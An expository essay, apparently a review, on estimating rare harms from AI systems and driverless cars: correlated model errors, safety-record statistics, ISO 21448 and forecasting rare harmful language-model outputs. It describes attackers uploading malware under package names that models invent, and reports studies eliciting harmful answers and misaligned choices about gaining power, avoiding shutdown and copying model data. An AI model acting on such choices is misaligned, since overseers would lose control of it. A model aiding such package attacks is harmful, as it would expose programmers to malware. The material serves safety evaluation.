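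Random picking is a weak baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) allowed for this by using other models' answers to estimate how strongly each question drew models to the same mistake. Across 38 models and ten sets of questions, a modest amount of excess agreement remained. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, it averaged about 0.17 for the pairs of models with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs. Choosing models that write differently may therefore help a little, but this is a correlation, and they did not test whether such a choice makes a combined system more reliable.

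The correction helps explain why models agree, but the uncorrected figure is more relevant to harm. If two chatbots give a patient the same wrong dose, the patient is in just as much danger even if the mistake was an easy one to make.

The newest models show the pattern too. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors, ρ, was 0.56. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent judges that would carry as much statistical information as n correlated ones:

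effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

With n = 3 and ρ = 0.56, the result is about 1.4. If three independent judges were each right 92% of the time, their majority verdict would be right about 98% of the time. The three models' majority verdict was right 93.3% of the time, barely better than one model alone. The comparison covers only 400 pairs of answers, on which each model made roughly 30 errors, so the correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.42 to 0.68, though even 0.42 is far from independence.

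A correlation can also exaggerate the problem. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But the human range comes from other research, and the errors of any forecasters will correlate when an outcome surprises everyone, so part of the gap may come from the choice of questions.

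Programming offers a more direct test, because a program either gives the right output or doesn't. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-defence program, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs more often than chance would explain. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI systems that write code in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 if the failures had been independent. Many of the programs mistakenly used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

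Ron and colleagues found that taking a majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131. Much of this gain came from the 27 programs that never failed. Of the 11,844 trios with a perfect record, 10,296 must have included at least two of those programs, which would have outvoted any mistake by the third. But when two of the three programs make the same mistake, the majority vote returns that mistake. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites another experiment, with twelve models, in which a vote among five programs achieved less than half the improvement expected if the programs had failed independently.

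It isn't clear whether better models will make the problem worse. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among more accurate models, but *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that stronger models have more distinctive patterns of failure. The results may be compatible, because Kim and colleagues measured whether two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, while the programming study measured whether programs failed on the same inputs.

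### When someone looks for the trigger

As with jailbreaks, the natural frequency f stops being informative once people produce the trigger on purpose.

Suppose a certain pattern of stripes makes the invented fleet's cars brake hard, and ordinary traffic puts that pattern in front of a car once in a billion miles. The fleet will meet it once in ten years. If one encounter in ten ends in an injury crash, the flaw will cause one such crash per century, and a company with limited time would reasonably fix something else first. Then somebody posts a video about the stripes. The frequency now depends on how many people print the pattern and hold it up as a prank. About nine displays a day, or 3,200 a year, would cancel the fleet's whole benefit. People who wanted to hurt someone would choose fast roads and wet evenings, which would also raise h. If half of their attempts caused an injury crash,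 fewer than two attempts a day would cancel the benefit.

An attacker can also turn a common but harmless error into a dangerous one. Programmers often install ready-made software, called packages, by typing their names, and language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Normally the installation fails. But anyone can register an unused name with the public services that distribute packages, so an attacker can upload malicious software under a name that a model recommends and wait for a programmer to install it.

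*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five models on nearly 40,000 programming prompts each and found 2,282 invented package names. All five models invented the same 104 names, which were less than 5% of the total but accounted for 42% of all mentions of invented packages. A shared error is therefore more useful to an attacker, who can reach the customers of several companies by exploiting one name.

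Neither the existence of a vulnerability nor the natural frequency of its trigger is a good guide to the chance of an attack. Only about 1% of the invented names had an owner six months later, and some of those owners may have been researchers or people protecting the names. Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident, and he found no sign that this led to more registrations, though the study was small and few people are known to have downloaded the list. However, at least 23 package names that the models suggested had previously hosted malicious software.

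### One extreme event

An expected 10 crashes a year can mean 10 crashes every year or a 1% chance each year of 1,000 crashes. ISO/IEC Guide 51, an international guide to writing safety standards, defines risk by both the probability and the severity of harm, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Multiplying the two gives the same result in both cases, although only the first would appear in a typical year's figures.

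For a taxi fleet, the number of cars roughly limits the damage. If a bad update made every car in the invented fleet crash and injure someone, there would be 2,500 injury crashes. The yearly chance of such an update would have to be almost 13% to cancel out the 320 crashes that the fleet prevents each year. A 1% chance would add an average of 25 injury crashes a year, which is a good reason to release updates gradually but leaves the balance strongly positive.

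A general-purpose language model has no comparable ceiling. Ziosi and colleagues list help with sophisticated cyberattacks among the risks of the most advanced systems, and the damage from an attack on a hospital network or a power grid doesn't depend on how many people use the model. Imagine a chatbot that prevents 320 injuries a year through good medical advice but has a flaw that each year creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster with 10 million injuries. The expected harm is 1,000 injuries a year, about three times the benefit. Yet there is a 99.8% chance that twenty years will pass without the disaster, in which case the record will show 6,400 injuries prevented and no harm from the flaw. If the true chance is 1 in 100,000, the expected harm is only 100 injuries a year, less than the benefit. Twenty years without a disaster would barely help distinguish between these two probabilities,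 so nobody could tell from the record whether the chatbot's expected benefit exceeds its expected harm.

This arithmetic is easy to abuse, because anyone can condemn a product by imagining a large enough catastrophe, or defend it by imagining that it will prevent one. A serious estimate must specify how the flaw would lead to the disaster. It also needs a baseline, as estimates of ordinary harm do. If someone could cause the same disaster almost as easily with a search engine, most of the 1 in 10,000 risk should not count against the chatbot.

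### The R-BED framework

In *R-BED* (Risk-Based Evaluability Design), Srivastava (2026) proposes a procedure for deciding whether the evidence about an AI system justifies deploying it. The procedure addresses several of the ways the simple sum goes wrong. It applies to the model together with its tools, permissions and safeguards, because a model that can move money can do harm that it couldn't do in a plain chat window.

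Srivastava treats a failure and a harm as different events. A taxi can misread a road marking without hurting anyone, and it can hurt someone while doing exactly what its engineers intended. The framework therefore calculates the expected loss separately for three routes to harm:

| Route to harm | Expected loss | Example from an invented taxi fleet |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure** | Chance of the failure × chance that it leads to harm × average severity | A car misreads temporary markings and hits a barrier |
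| **Intended behaviour** | Chance of harm from correct behaviour × average severity | A car stops beside a cycle lane, as its rules allow, and a passenger's door hits a cyclist |
| **Misuse** | Chance of an attempt × chance that it succeeds × average severity | Somebody holds up the striped pattern and a car brakes |

Splitting the expected loss from failures into three factors shows how a safeguard can reduce it without making failures less frequent. In one of Srivastava's invented comparisons, an AI agent fails in 4% of sessions, 80% of the failures cause harm, and the average harm is 60 units, so the expected loss is 0.04 × 0.80 × 60 = 1.92 units per session. An independent check on the agent's actions leaves the failure rate at 4% but reduces the share of failures that cause harm to 1%. The average harm rises to 70 units because the cases that still get through are the larger ones, but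 the expected loss falls to 0.028 units per session. Someone who measured only the failure rate would miss this reduction.

When a flaw causes harm through intended behaviour, it is likely to stay undiscovered in ordinary testing, because testers usually compare what a system did with what it was supposed to do, and here the two match. The San Francisco blackout is hard to classify as either a failure or intended behaviour. Each car that asked for confirmation was following its procedure, so the delay counts as a failure only if Waymo had committed to answering within a certain time.

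Srivastava warns that the chance of attempted misuse changes as attackers respond to the system and its safeguards. An estimate therefore holds only for the version testers tried and the amount of effort they put in.

Srivastava requires developers to record residual risk as an upper bound or state that they cannot estimate it, rather than leave it at zero by default. His main example, also invented, is a customer-service agent that must not issue refunds above a limit. Testers try to force 25 such refunds and none goes through, but this is compatible with a true rate as high as 13.7%, above the developers' 10% maximum for a small trial, so the claim that the agent is safe stays unresolved. After the developers add a new safeguard, none of 60 attempts succeeds, the upper bound falls to 6%, and the claim passes. Nobody has data on whether the refund policy itself harms customers, so the developers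 record that they cannot estimate that risk.

The same rule would change how the taxi company reports its benefit. If its engineers could show that unknown flaws cause at most 0.5 injury crashes per million miles, it could claim to prevent at least 100 × (3.2 − 0.5) = 270 crashes a year. If they could not support any upper limit, the company should report 320 minus an unknown number.

Srivastava is equally strict about shared causes of failure. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time and another fails 20% of the time, both will fail together 2% of the time if their failures are independent. Without evidence of independence, the developer must use the full possible range, from 0% to 10%. For systems that could do severe harm, the developer must also describe at least one serious but plausible disaster, such as the failure of a component that everything else relies on, and work out whether people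 could cope with it. This doesn't require a probability, so it is useful for events like the phone-network failure, whose frequency is mostly guesswork.

These rules bar a developer from fully deploying a system while a claim about a severe harm is unresolved, even if the system does a great deal of good on average. In the invented fleet, that could mean 320 additional injury crashes for every year of waiting. Srivastava allows limited use in the meantime if a tested safeguard blocks the route to the severe harm, which would preserve some of the benefit. How much is unknown, because nobody has yet tested whether the framework leads to better decisions. Srivastava acknowledges this and adds that a system can satisfy every rule and still be unsafe if the tests behind the record were poor.

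## What a clean safety record can prove

Nobody can tell from a clean record alone whether a product is free of flaws or people haven't used it enough for a flaw to show. But a short calculation gives an upper limit on how often the product fails, and once testers have found a few failures, they can also estimate how much they have missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product has the same probability p of failing on each use, and that the uses are independent, so a failure in one doesn't change the chance of a failure in another. The chance of one use without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of n such uses in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ.

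If p is high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. The usual convention is to reject any value of p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons for complications they have not yet seen, provided they have had more than 30 patients. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a certain complication still can't rule out a risk of 1 in 100. The 6% ceiling in Srivastava's refund example comes from a slightly stricter version of the same calculation, with about 3.7 in place of 3.

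For a chatbot with no failures in 3 million conversations, the ceiling on its failure rate is one per million conversations. If it handles a billion conversations a day, it could still fail up to 1,000 times a day. Lowering the ceiling to one failure a day would take 3 billion conversations without a failure.

A clean safety record only puts a ceiling on the rate of harm, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, when a side effect is discovered only after a medicine is on sale, drug regulators' guidance is to base its official frequency on the rule of three, which can make it look more common than it is. If none of 3,000 trial patients had the side effect, its frequency would be listed as up to 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in 100,000.

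Under the 5% convention, a clean record can also be due to luck. If 20 companies each sold a chatbot that fails once per million conversations, about one would have no failures in its first 3 million. That company would also be the most likely to advertise its record. A stricter 99% ceiling is 4.6 ÷ n. One failure during the run raises the 95% ceiling from 3 ÷ n to about 4.7 ÷ n.

All of this assumes that somebody would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before trusting a report that they found none. If reviewers notice only a fraction d of failures, the ceiling becomes 3 ÷ (n × d). If the chatbot's reviewers catch one harmful conversation in ten, 3 million apparently clean conversations provide only as much evidence as 300,000 would if reviewers caught every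 failure, and the ceiling rises to 10,000 failures a day.

### How far a car must drive

Deaths are hard to overlook, so detection is less of a problem for cars. The difficulty is distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the American research institute RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Treating each mile as one use gives

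3 ÷ (1.09 ÷ 100 million) ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

The required distance has barely changed since then. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the distance to about 272 million miles. The agency's estimate for the first half of 2026 is 1.02, according to Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026). At that rate, the distance would be 294 million miles. But the full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate tends to be lower in the first half of a year (in 2025 it was 1.05 before July and 1.15 afterwards).

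Waymo's driverless cars had covered 271.3 million miles by June 2026. Kalra and Paddock thought it impossible to drive that far before putting the cars on sale, and Waymo doesn't contradict them, since it drove most of those miles while running a taxi service. Even a fleet with no deaths over 272 million miles would only have shown, at the 95% confidence level, that it is no worse than the average human driver. Showing that it is twice as safe would take twice the distance. With a single death, the fleet would need about 430 million miles to show that it is no worse. Waymo's headline figure for its worst crashes combines deaths with serious injuries, so it doesn't show whether the fleet would pass this test.

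Measuring the death rate is harder still. Kalra and Paddock calculated that researchers would need to observe (1.96 ÷ 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths to know it to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the hundred cars. Measuring a safer fleet's death rate would take even longer, because the fleet would have to drive further to produce 96 deaths.

Counting more common events, such as injuries and crashes, would require only a few million clean miles. Bishop (2016), in a reply titled *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, argued that crashes may be the right measure because seat belts and airbags will still protect people when the car drives itself. By his reading of the RAND figures, a hundred cars driving 10,000 miles each could cover the necessary distance in a year.

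This works if driverless crashes are about as deadly as human ones. They may be less deadly, since many of the cars are empty. But a flaw that made a car ignore red lights on fast roads could add very few crashes and still add a lot of deaths.

A larger fleet can also build a safety record faster. Kalra (2016), in *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, notes that 10,000 cars could drive in six weeks what would take a hundred cars more than 12 years. She regards widespread deployment as the true test and warns that overly strict safety standards might prevent it. But 10,000 cars also expose far more people to any flaw the test is supposed to reveal.

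### Estimating the flaws nobody has found

The rule of three treats all failures alike. Testers who have found some failures can learn more by counting how often each type appears.

Suppose testers sample 5,000 uses of a chatbot. Some types of failure turn up again and again, but 40 types turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the wartime codebreakers I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next use will show a type of failure that the testers haven't seen before:

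40 ÷ 5,000 = 0.8%.

To see why, imagine that the testers shuffle the 5,000 uses and look at them one by one. The last use will reveal a new type of failure only if it contains one of the 40 types that appear in no other use. If no use contains more than one failure, exactly 40 of the 5,000 uses contain such a type, so the chance that one of them comes last is 0.8%. The next use outside the sample has almost the same chance of revealing a new type, because it comes after 5,000 uses instead of 4,999.

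The estimate measures how often new types will appear, but not how many there are or how serious they are. The 0.8% could come from 80 unseen types that each appear once in 10,000 uses, or from 8,000 that each appear once in a million. Those types could be spelling mistakes or instructions for overdosing.

The estimate also depends on what the testers count as a type. If they treat a wrong dose of ibuprofen and a wrong dose of paracetamol as separate types, each may appear once. If they put both under "wrong dose", that one type appears twice, and the estimate falls although the chatbot hasn't changed. A company that wants a lower estimate can get one by using broader categories.

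When a product has no recorded failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, which is implausible. The rule of three is more useful in this case because it shows that 5,000 uses without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of 3 ÷ 5,000, or 0.06%.

Capture–recapture estimates the number of flaws instead. Ecologists use it to count fish: they mark some, put them back, and see how many of the next catch have marks. To apply it to a product, two teams search for flaws separately. Say that one finds 30, the other finds 20, and 6 flaws are on both lists. The smaller list contains 6 of the other team's 30 flaws, or 20%. If that team found 20% of all the flaws too, its 20 discoveries imply a total of

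30 × 20 ÷ 6 = 100.

Together, the teams have found 30 + 20 − 6 = 44 flaws, which leaves about 56 undiscovered. Because the overlap is small, chance can change this estimate a lot. If the teams had found 4 flaws in common, the estimated total would be 150, and with 9 it would be 67.

A more serious problem arises when the teams search in the same way. Suppose there are 100 flaws, but both teams use the same methods, which can find only 40 of them. The first team finds 30 of those 40 and the second finds 20. Since the second team found half of the 40, we would expect it to have found half of the first team's 30, or 15. The estimate is then 30 × 20 ÷ 15 = 40. The teams have found 35 different flaws and conclude that only 5 remain, when the true number is 65. More work with the same methods would make them more confident in their estimate without moving it any closer to 100.

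The teams' tests can also differ too much. If one team tests a car only by day and the other only by night, they will find few of the same flaws, and the estimated total will be too large. Too much similarity is probably the more common problem with AI products, especially if the testers are language models, since those tend to make the same mistakes.

### Known and unknown hazards in ISO 21448

Car makers have a standard that addresses flaws nobody has found. ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality, divides driving scenarios into four areas, which Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025) list in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*. The examples in the table are not theirs:

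| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: the car stops at an ordinary red light | Area 2: the car may not stop for a flooded lane, and its maker knows this |
| **Unknown** | Area 4: soap bubbles drift across the street, which nobody has tested but the car can handle | Area 3: the car may pass a stopped school bus, and its maker has no idea |

Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on the car. A software update that lets the car handle the flooded lane safely moves that scenario from Area 2 to Area 1.

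The developer first specifies what the car should do and where it will drive, then identifies what could go wrong and how much risk is acceptable. As Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) explain in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, engineers next look for the shortcomings and triggers behind each hazard, test the known dangerous scenarios, and search for unknown ones. If the risk is too high at any stage, they change the design. Otherwise they evaluate the remaining risk, release the car and keep watching for new problems.

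Engineers can evaluate known hazardous scenarios (Area 2) directly, one by one. For unknown hazardous scenarios (Area 3), they have to show with "sufficient confidence" that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, 2024, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*). One method is to vary the details of a scenario, at random or systematically, until something unexpected happens. Counting scenarios isn't enough, because a single common one can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones.

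Engineers must also allow for triggers and dangerous situations that tend to occur together. Suppose low sun blinds a car's camera 1% of the time and children are crossing ahead 2% of the time. If the two were unrelated, they would coincide 0.02% of the time. But the sun is often low during the school run. If children are crossing during 20% of the time the camera is blinded, the two coincide 0.2% of the time, ten times as often.

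Measuring how often such things happen takes a lot of data. Reichenbächer and colleagues, two of whom work at Mercedes-Benz, are developing a way to gather it from customers' cars. They argue that roadside observation can't capture some events, such as a driver unexpectedly taking over.

The standard is much less specific about when a developer has looked hard enough. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023) notes that the standard (SOTIF is short for its title) suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no way to determine how many hazardous scenarios exist or how likely they are. It reviews 159 papers on generating test scenarios and concludes that existing techniques don't meet the standard's requirements. Manufacturers can't feasibly cover every real-world situation, so they are unsure when they may release a car. Good–Turing could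 supply part of the missing measure by estimating how often unseen types will appear, but somebody would still have to decide what counts as a type.

### Many rare triggers

In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) doubt that developers can feasibly produce the proof that ISO 21448 appears to require, because the conditions that trigger unsafe behavior have a heavy-tailed distribution. Each trigger in the tail is so rare that testers will probably never encounter it, but there are so many that cars on the road encounter one or another quite often.

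Suppose a developer simulates 10 billion miles of driving, using 100 million miles of recordings from real roads, and checks the results with 10 million miles of road tests. A trigger that occurs once in 100 million miles has about a 37% chance of being absent from the recordings and a 90% chance of being absent from the road tests. The simulation can replay and vary the recordings, but it is unlikely to include a trigger that nobody recorded or thought of.

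How much further testing would help depends on how the risk is spread. Imagine two cars, each of which meets a dangerous trigger 1,000 times per 100 million miles. The first car has 1,000 different triggers, each of which occurs once in 100 million miles. The second has 100,000, each of which occurs once in 10 billion miles. Engineers fix every trigger as soon as they see it. The table gives the number of dangerous encounters per 100 million miles that remain:

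| Miles of testing | Car with 1,000 triggers | Car with 100,000 rarer triggers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 100 million | 368 | 990 |
| 500 million | 7 | 951 |
| 1 billion | Fewer than 1 | 905 |

If one in 500 encounters with a trigger kills somebody, the car with 1,000 triggers is already safer than the average human driver after 100 million miles of testing, with about 0.7 deaths per 100 million miles. The other car still has 1.8 after a billion miles of testing and would need about 6 billion to match human drivers, even though its engineers fix everything they find.

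Engineers can at least use Good–Turing as a warning. If they log every trigger they meet, including repeats of those they have fixed, then after 100 million miles about 368 of the first car's triggers will have appeared exactly once, compared with about 990 of the second car's. In both cases this matches the number of dangerous encounters that remain. A developer can therefore easily detect a heavy tail, but removing it is harder.

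### Positive trust balance

Koopman and Wagner propose that developers release a self-driving car on a *positive trust balance*, which requires evidence for a reasonable expectation that the car is safe enough and a commitment to reduce the remaining uncertainty once it is on the road. Developers usually assume that they need high confidence that the car is safer than human drivers before they deploy it.

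Under the proposal, developers must test as much as is reasonably practicable and follow rigorous engineering practices, including the established standards for conventional software. After release, they must monitor the cars and correct the causes of near misses as well as crashes. They also need a strong safety culture, because much of this depends on their acting on bad news.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the evidence before release gives a fleet a 90% chance of having 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles and a 10% chance of having 3. The expected rate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3 = 0.75, which is lower than the human rate of 1.10. But there is still a 10% chance that the fleet is nearly three times as dangerous as human drivers.

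After 10 million miles, the company probably couldn't tell from deaths alone which fleet it has, since even the bad one would average only 0.3 deaths. But if there are 100 near misses for every death, the good fleet would have about 5 near misses and the bad one about 30. If the company counted about 30, it could take the cars off the road, probably before anyone had died.

The weak point of this calculation is the 90%, which nobody can measure directly. If the chance of the good fleet is 75% instead, the expected rate is 1.125, slightly worse than the human rate, and the company should keep testing. A heavy tail makes the probability harder to estimate, because the testing meant to inform it has missed most of the triggers. A developer that wants to launch can easily persuade itself that 90% is about right.

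Koopman and Wagner anticipate some ways companies might abuse the idea. They say a company can't justify a low standard for the first release by saying that updates will fix the bugs, or use the immaturity of machine learning as an excuse for neglecting ordinary software safety. But outsiders will struggle to judge a company's safety culture, and a regulator can hardly revoke a permit because the culture seems poor. The commitment would be more credible if the company agreed in advance to stop driving after a set number of near misses and let someone else count them.

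Near misses are also an imperfect warning. Some flaws may cause a crash without causing a near miss first, and a company may fail to recognise what a near miss means, as Waymo at first did with the school bus.

Pedestrians and other drivers bear risk from testing without having agreed to help a company reduce its uncertainty. That seems a good reason to begin with a small pilot, which Koopman and Wagner's approach allows, provided the pilot is expected to be safe before it starts. It is a weaker reason to wait for proof, because human drivers also put people on the same streets at risk in the meantime. If proof would take 6 billion miles of testing, demanding it amounts to a ban, and people who demand it should defend it as one.

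### What breaks each method

Each of these methods uses a product's past to draw conclusions about its future. Four common changes or mistakes can make that unsafe:

| Method | Software updates | New places | Dependent uses | Attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Rule of three** | Clean uses of the old version may not count | The ceiling applies only to the old mix of uses | Related uses count as many when they are worth one | Ordinary use reveals little about triggers chosen on purpose |
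| **Good–Turing** | An update can add new types of failure | Unseen types may be more common there | Repeats make a rare type look common, so the estimate is too low | Attackers look for unseen types deliberately |
| **Capture–recapture** | Both teams must test the same version | The total omits flaws that only local conditions trigger | Shared methods make the total too small | Attackers may use methods that neither team tried |
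| **ISO 21448 evaluation** | Engineers must reassess whatever the update affects | Scenarios occur with different frequencies | Triggers and dangerous situations may coincide | Normal traffic data understate how often the trigger will occur |
| **Positive trust balance** | Near misses with the old version may not predict the new one | The company needs a new expectation of safety | One shared fault can cause many crashes before anyone reacts | The first attack may come without a near miss |

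Updates are the most common problem. If a company changes its chatbot after 2.9 million of its 3 million clean conversations, only 100,000 involve the current version, and the ceiling on the failure rate rises from one per million to 30 per million. Discarding the old conversations is too strict if the update only changed the colour of a button. But to keep counting them, the developer needs a reason to think the update couldn't have changed how those conversations went. Koopman and Wagner argue for relying on feedback partly because they consider it too expensive to repeat full-scale road testing for every periodic update.

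Fixing a flaw does not restore a clean safety record. If a self-driving car hits a cyclist after 200 million clean miles and engineers correct the cause, they cannot leave out the crash and keep counting from 200 million. They must either count the crash along with the old miles or restart the count with the new software.

A clean overall record can be a poor guide to safety in a new market. Suppose that only 1,000 of the 3 million conversations were in Swahili. For Swahili speakers, the record supports a ceiling of 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%, which is 3,000 times the overall ceiling. If the company then launches in Tanzania, the 0.3% ceiling is the relevant one. For any trigger, the ceiling on the failure rate when it is present depends on the number of encounters with that trigger, not the total number of uses.

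Dependence between observations is easier to miss because the count still looks large. If the 3 million conversations came from 30,000 people who had 100 each, and a flaw affects either all of a person's conversations or none, the company has only 30,000 independent observations. It can claim that the flaw affects fewer than 1 in 10,000 people, but not that it affects fewer than 1 in a million conversations. Similarly, 1,000 taxis that run for three years without a citywide failure provide 3,000 car-years of driving but only three years of evidence about the phone network. By the rule of three, such failures could still happen as often as once a year.

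Errors can be linked within a single journey. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a camera system that fails to detect an obstacle. Missing it in one image does little harm, because the car can brake harder a moment later, but missing it repeatedly on the approach can cause a crash. Whatever hid the obstacle in one image, such as fog or an odd shape, will probably still be there in the next, so repeated misses are more likely than they would be if the errors were independent. With independent errors, a system that misses 1% of obstacles in any one image would miss an obstacle ten times in a row with a probability of 1 in 100 billion billion.

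The rule of three is least reliable for attacks, because attackers' uses of a product aren't a random sample of everyone else's. A company can red-team the product and count the failed attempts, which also gives an upper limit on the rate of successful attacks, but only for attackers with skills, tools and patience similar to the red team's.

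## Forecasting rare harmful outputs of language models

By the rule of three, a language model that gives no harmful answers in a test of 3,000 prompts could still give one in every thousand. Safety tests typically contain hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send the most popular models billions a day. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of 1 in 100,000 per query. A test of 3,000 queries has a 97% chance of missing it. The chance that it appears at least once in 100,000 queries is

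1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%,

and in a billion queries it will appear about 10,000 times.

Checking a billion answers before every release is impractical, but developers can get more information from each test query and use it to estimate what would happen with many more queries.

### From a small test to a large deployment

The same query can get both harmless and harmful answers. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures each query's elicitation probability, the probability that an answer to that query will show a given behaviour. A test that only counts harmful answers may not distinguish a query with an elicitation probability of 1 in 100 from one with a probability of 1 in a billion, because both may get only refusals during the test.

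The simplest way to measure an elicitation probability is to send the same query many times and count the harmful answers. Researchers who can see the probability a model assigns to each possible next word can also calculate the chance of one particular answer directly, which takes much less compute.

Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. A deployment with 100,000 queries will probably include one so dangerous that only about one query in 100,000 is as bad. A test of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain such a query, so researchers have to estimate its elicitation probability from those of the less dangerous queries in the test.

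Jones and colleagues do this with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate a once-a-century flood from a few decades of records. According to the theory, the highest values of many random quantities follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern known as Gumbel. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p rises. If the Gumbel pattern holds, the highest scores satisfy

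ln(1/n) ≈ a × ψ(n) + b,

where ψ(n) is the score that one query in n reaches, and a and b are constants. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then use the line to predict ψ(n) for a much larger n.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁸, and one in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved with ten times as many queries. If the trend follows a straight line, it will halve again with every further factor of ten, so one query in 10,000 should reach 10⁻² and one in 100,000 should reach 10⁻¹. A test that sent each of 1,000 queries once would almost certainly find nothing, but the worst query in 100,000 would produce the behaviour one time in ten.

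### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on misuse and on misaligned actions. For misuse, a Claude model without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers measured how likely four Claude models were to respond with a specific harmful sentence, or a key word in it. For misaligned actions, they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own data elsewhere. They asked the questions under about 100,000 different system prompts, which are the standing instructions a company gives a model.

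The forecasts started from 100 to 1,000 queries and mostly predicted results for 10,000 to 90,000. The table shows the typical factor by which they were off, converted from average errors on a logarithmic scale. The simpler method fits a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries instead of fitting a line to the ten highest.

| Forecast | Typical error, extreme-value method | Typical error, simpler method |
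|---|---|---|
| **Misuse:** highest elicitation probability among the new queries | 47 times | 235 times |
| **Misuse:** share of queries above a chosen elicitation probability | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| **Misuse:** chance of at least one harmful output | 19 times | 330 times |
| **Misaligned actions:** share of system prompts under which the model prefers the misaligned answer | 11 times | 12,500 times |

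An average error of 47 times means that when the forecast is 1 in 1,000, the true value could be 1 in 21 or 1 in 47,000. Still, 72% of the forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were within a factor of ten of the true value, and much larger errors in the rest raised the average. The extreme-value method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

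The chance that a model produces one exact sentence is a crude measure of harm, because the model can give the same information in many wordings. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled hundreds of answers to each query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a key word anywhere in the answer. The typical error in forecasting the highest elicitation probability fell to a factor of about 1.5. However, these forecasts extended to only 10,000 queries, and the probabilities had to be high enough to measure with a few hundred answers.

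None of the experiments extrapolated by more than about a thousandfold, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would be a millionfold. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work at that scale because it requires only a somewhat longer line on the graph, but a small error in the slope matters more as the line gets longer. In the hypothetical example, the exponent halves with each factor of ten, and the worst query reaches an elicitation probability of 50% after about 5 million queries. If the exponent shrank by a factor of 1.5 instead of 2, that would take about 2.4 billion queries, and ten data points are limited evidence for distinguishing the two slopes.

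### Measuring very small probabilities

The forecasts need accurate elicitation probabilities for the most dangerous queries. Measuring a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeating a query takes tens of thousands of answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs fewer answers.

They first showed that checking only one answer per request can miss much of a model's harmful behavior. They sent 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small open-weight models. When each model gave only its most predictable answer, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them and Qwen to 64%.

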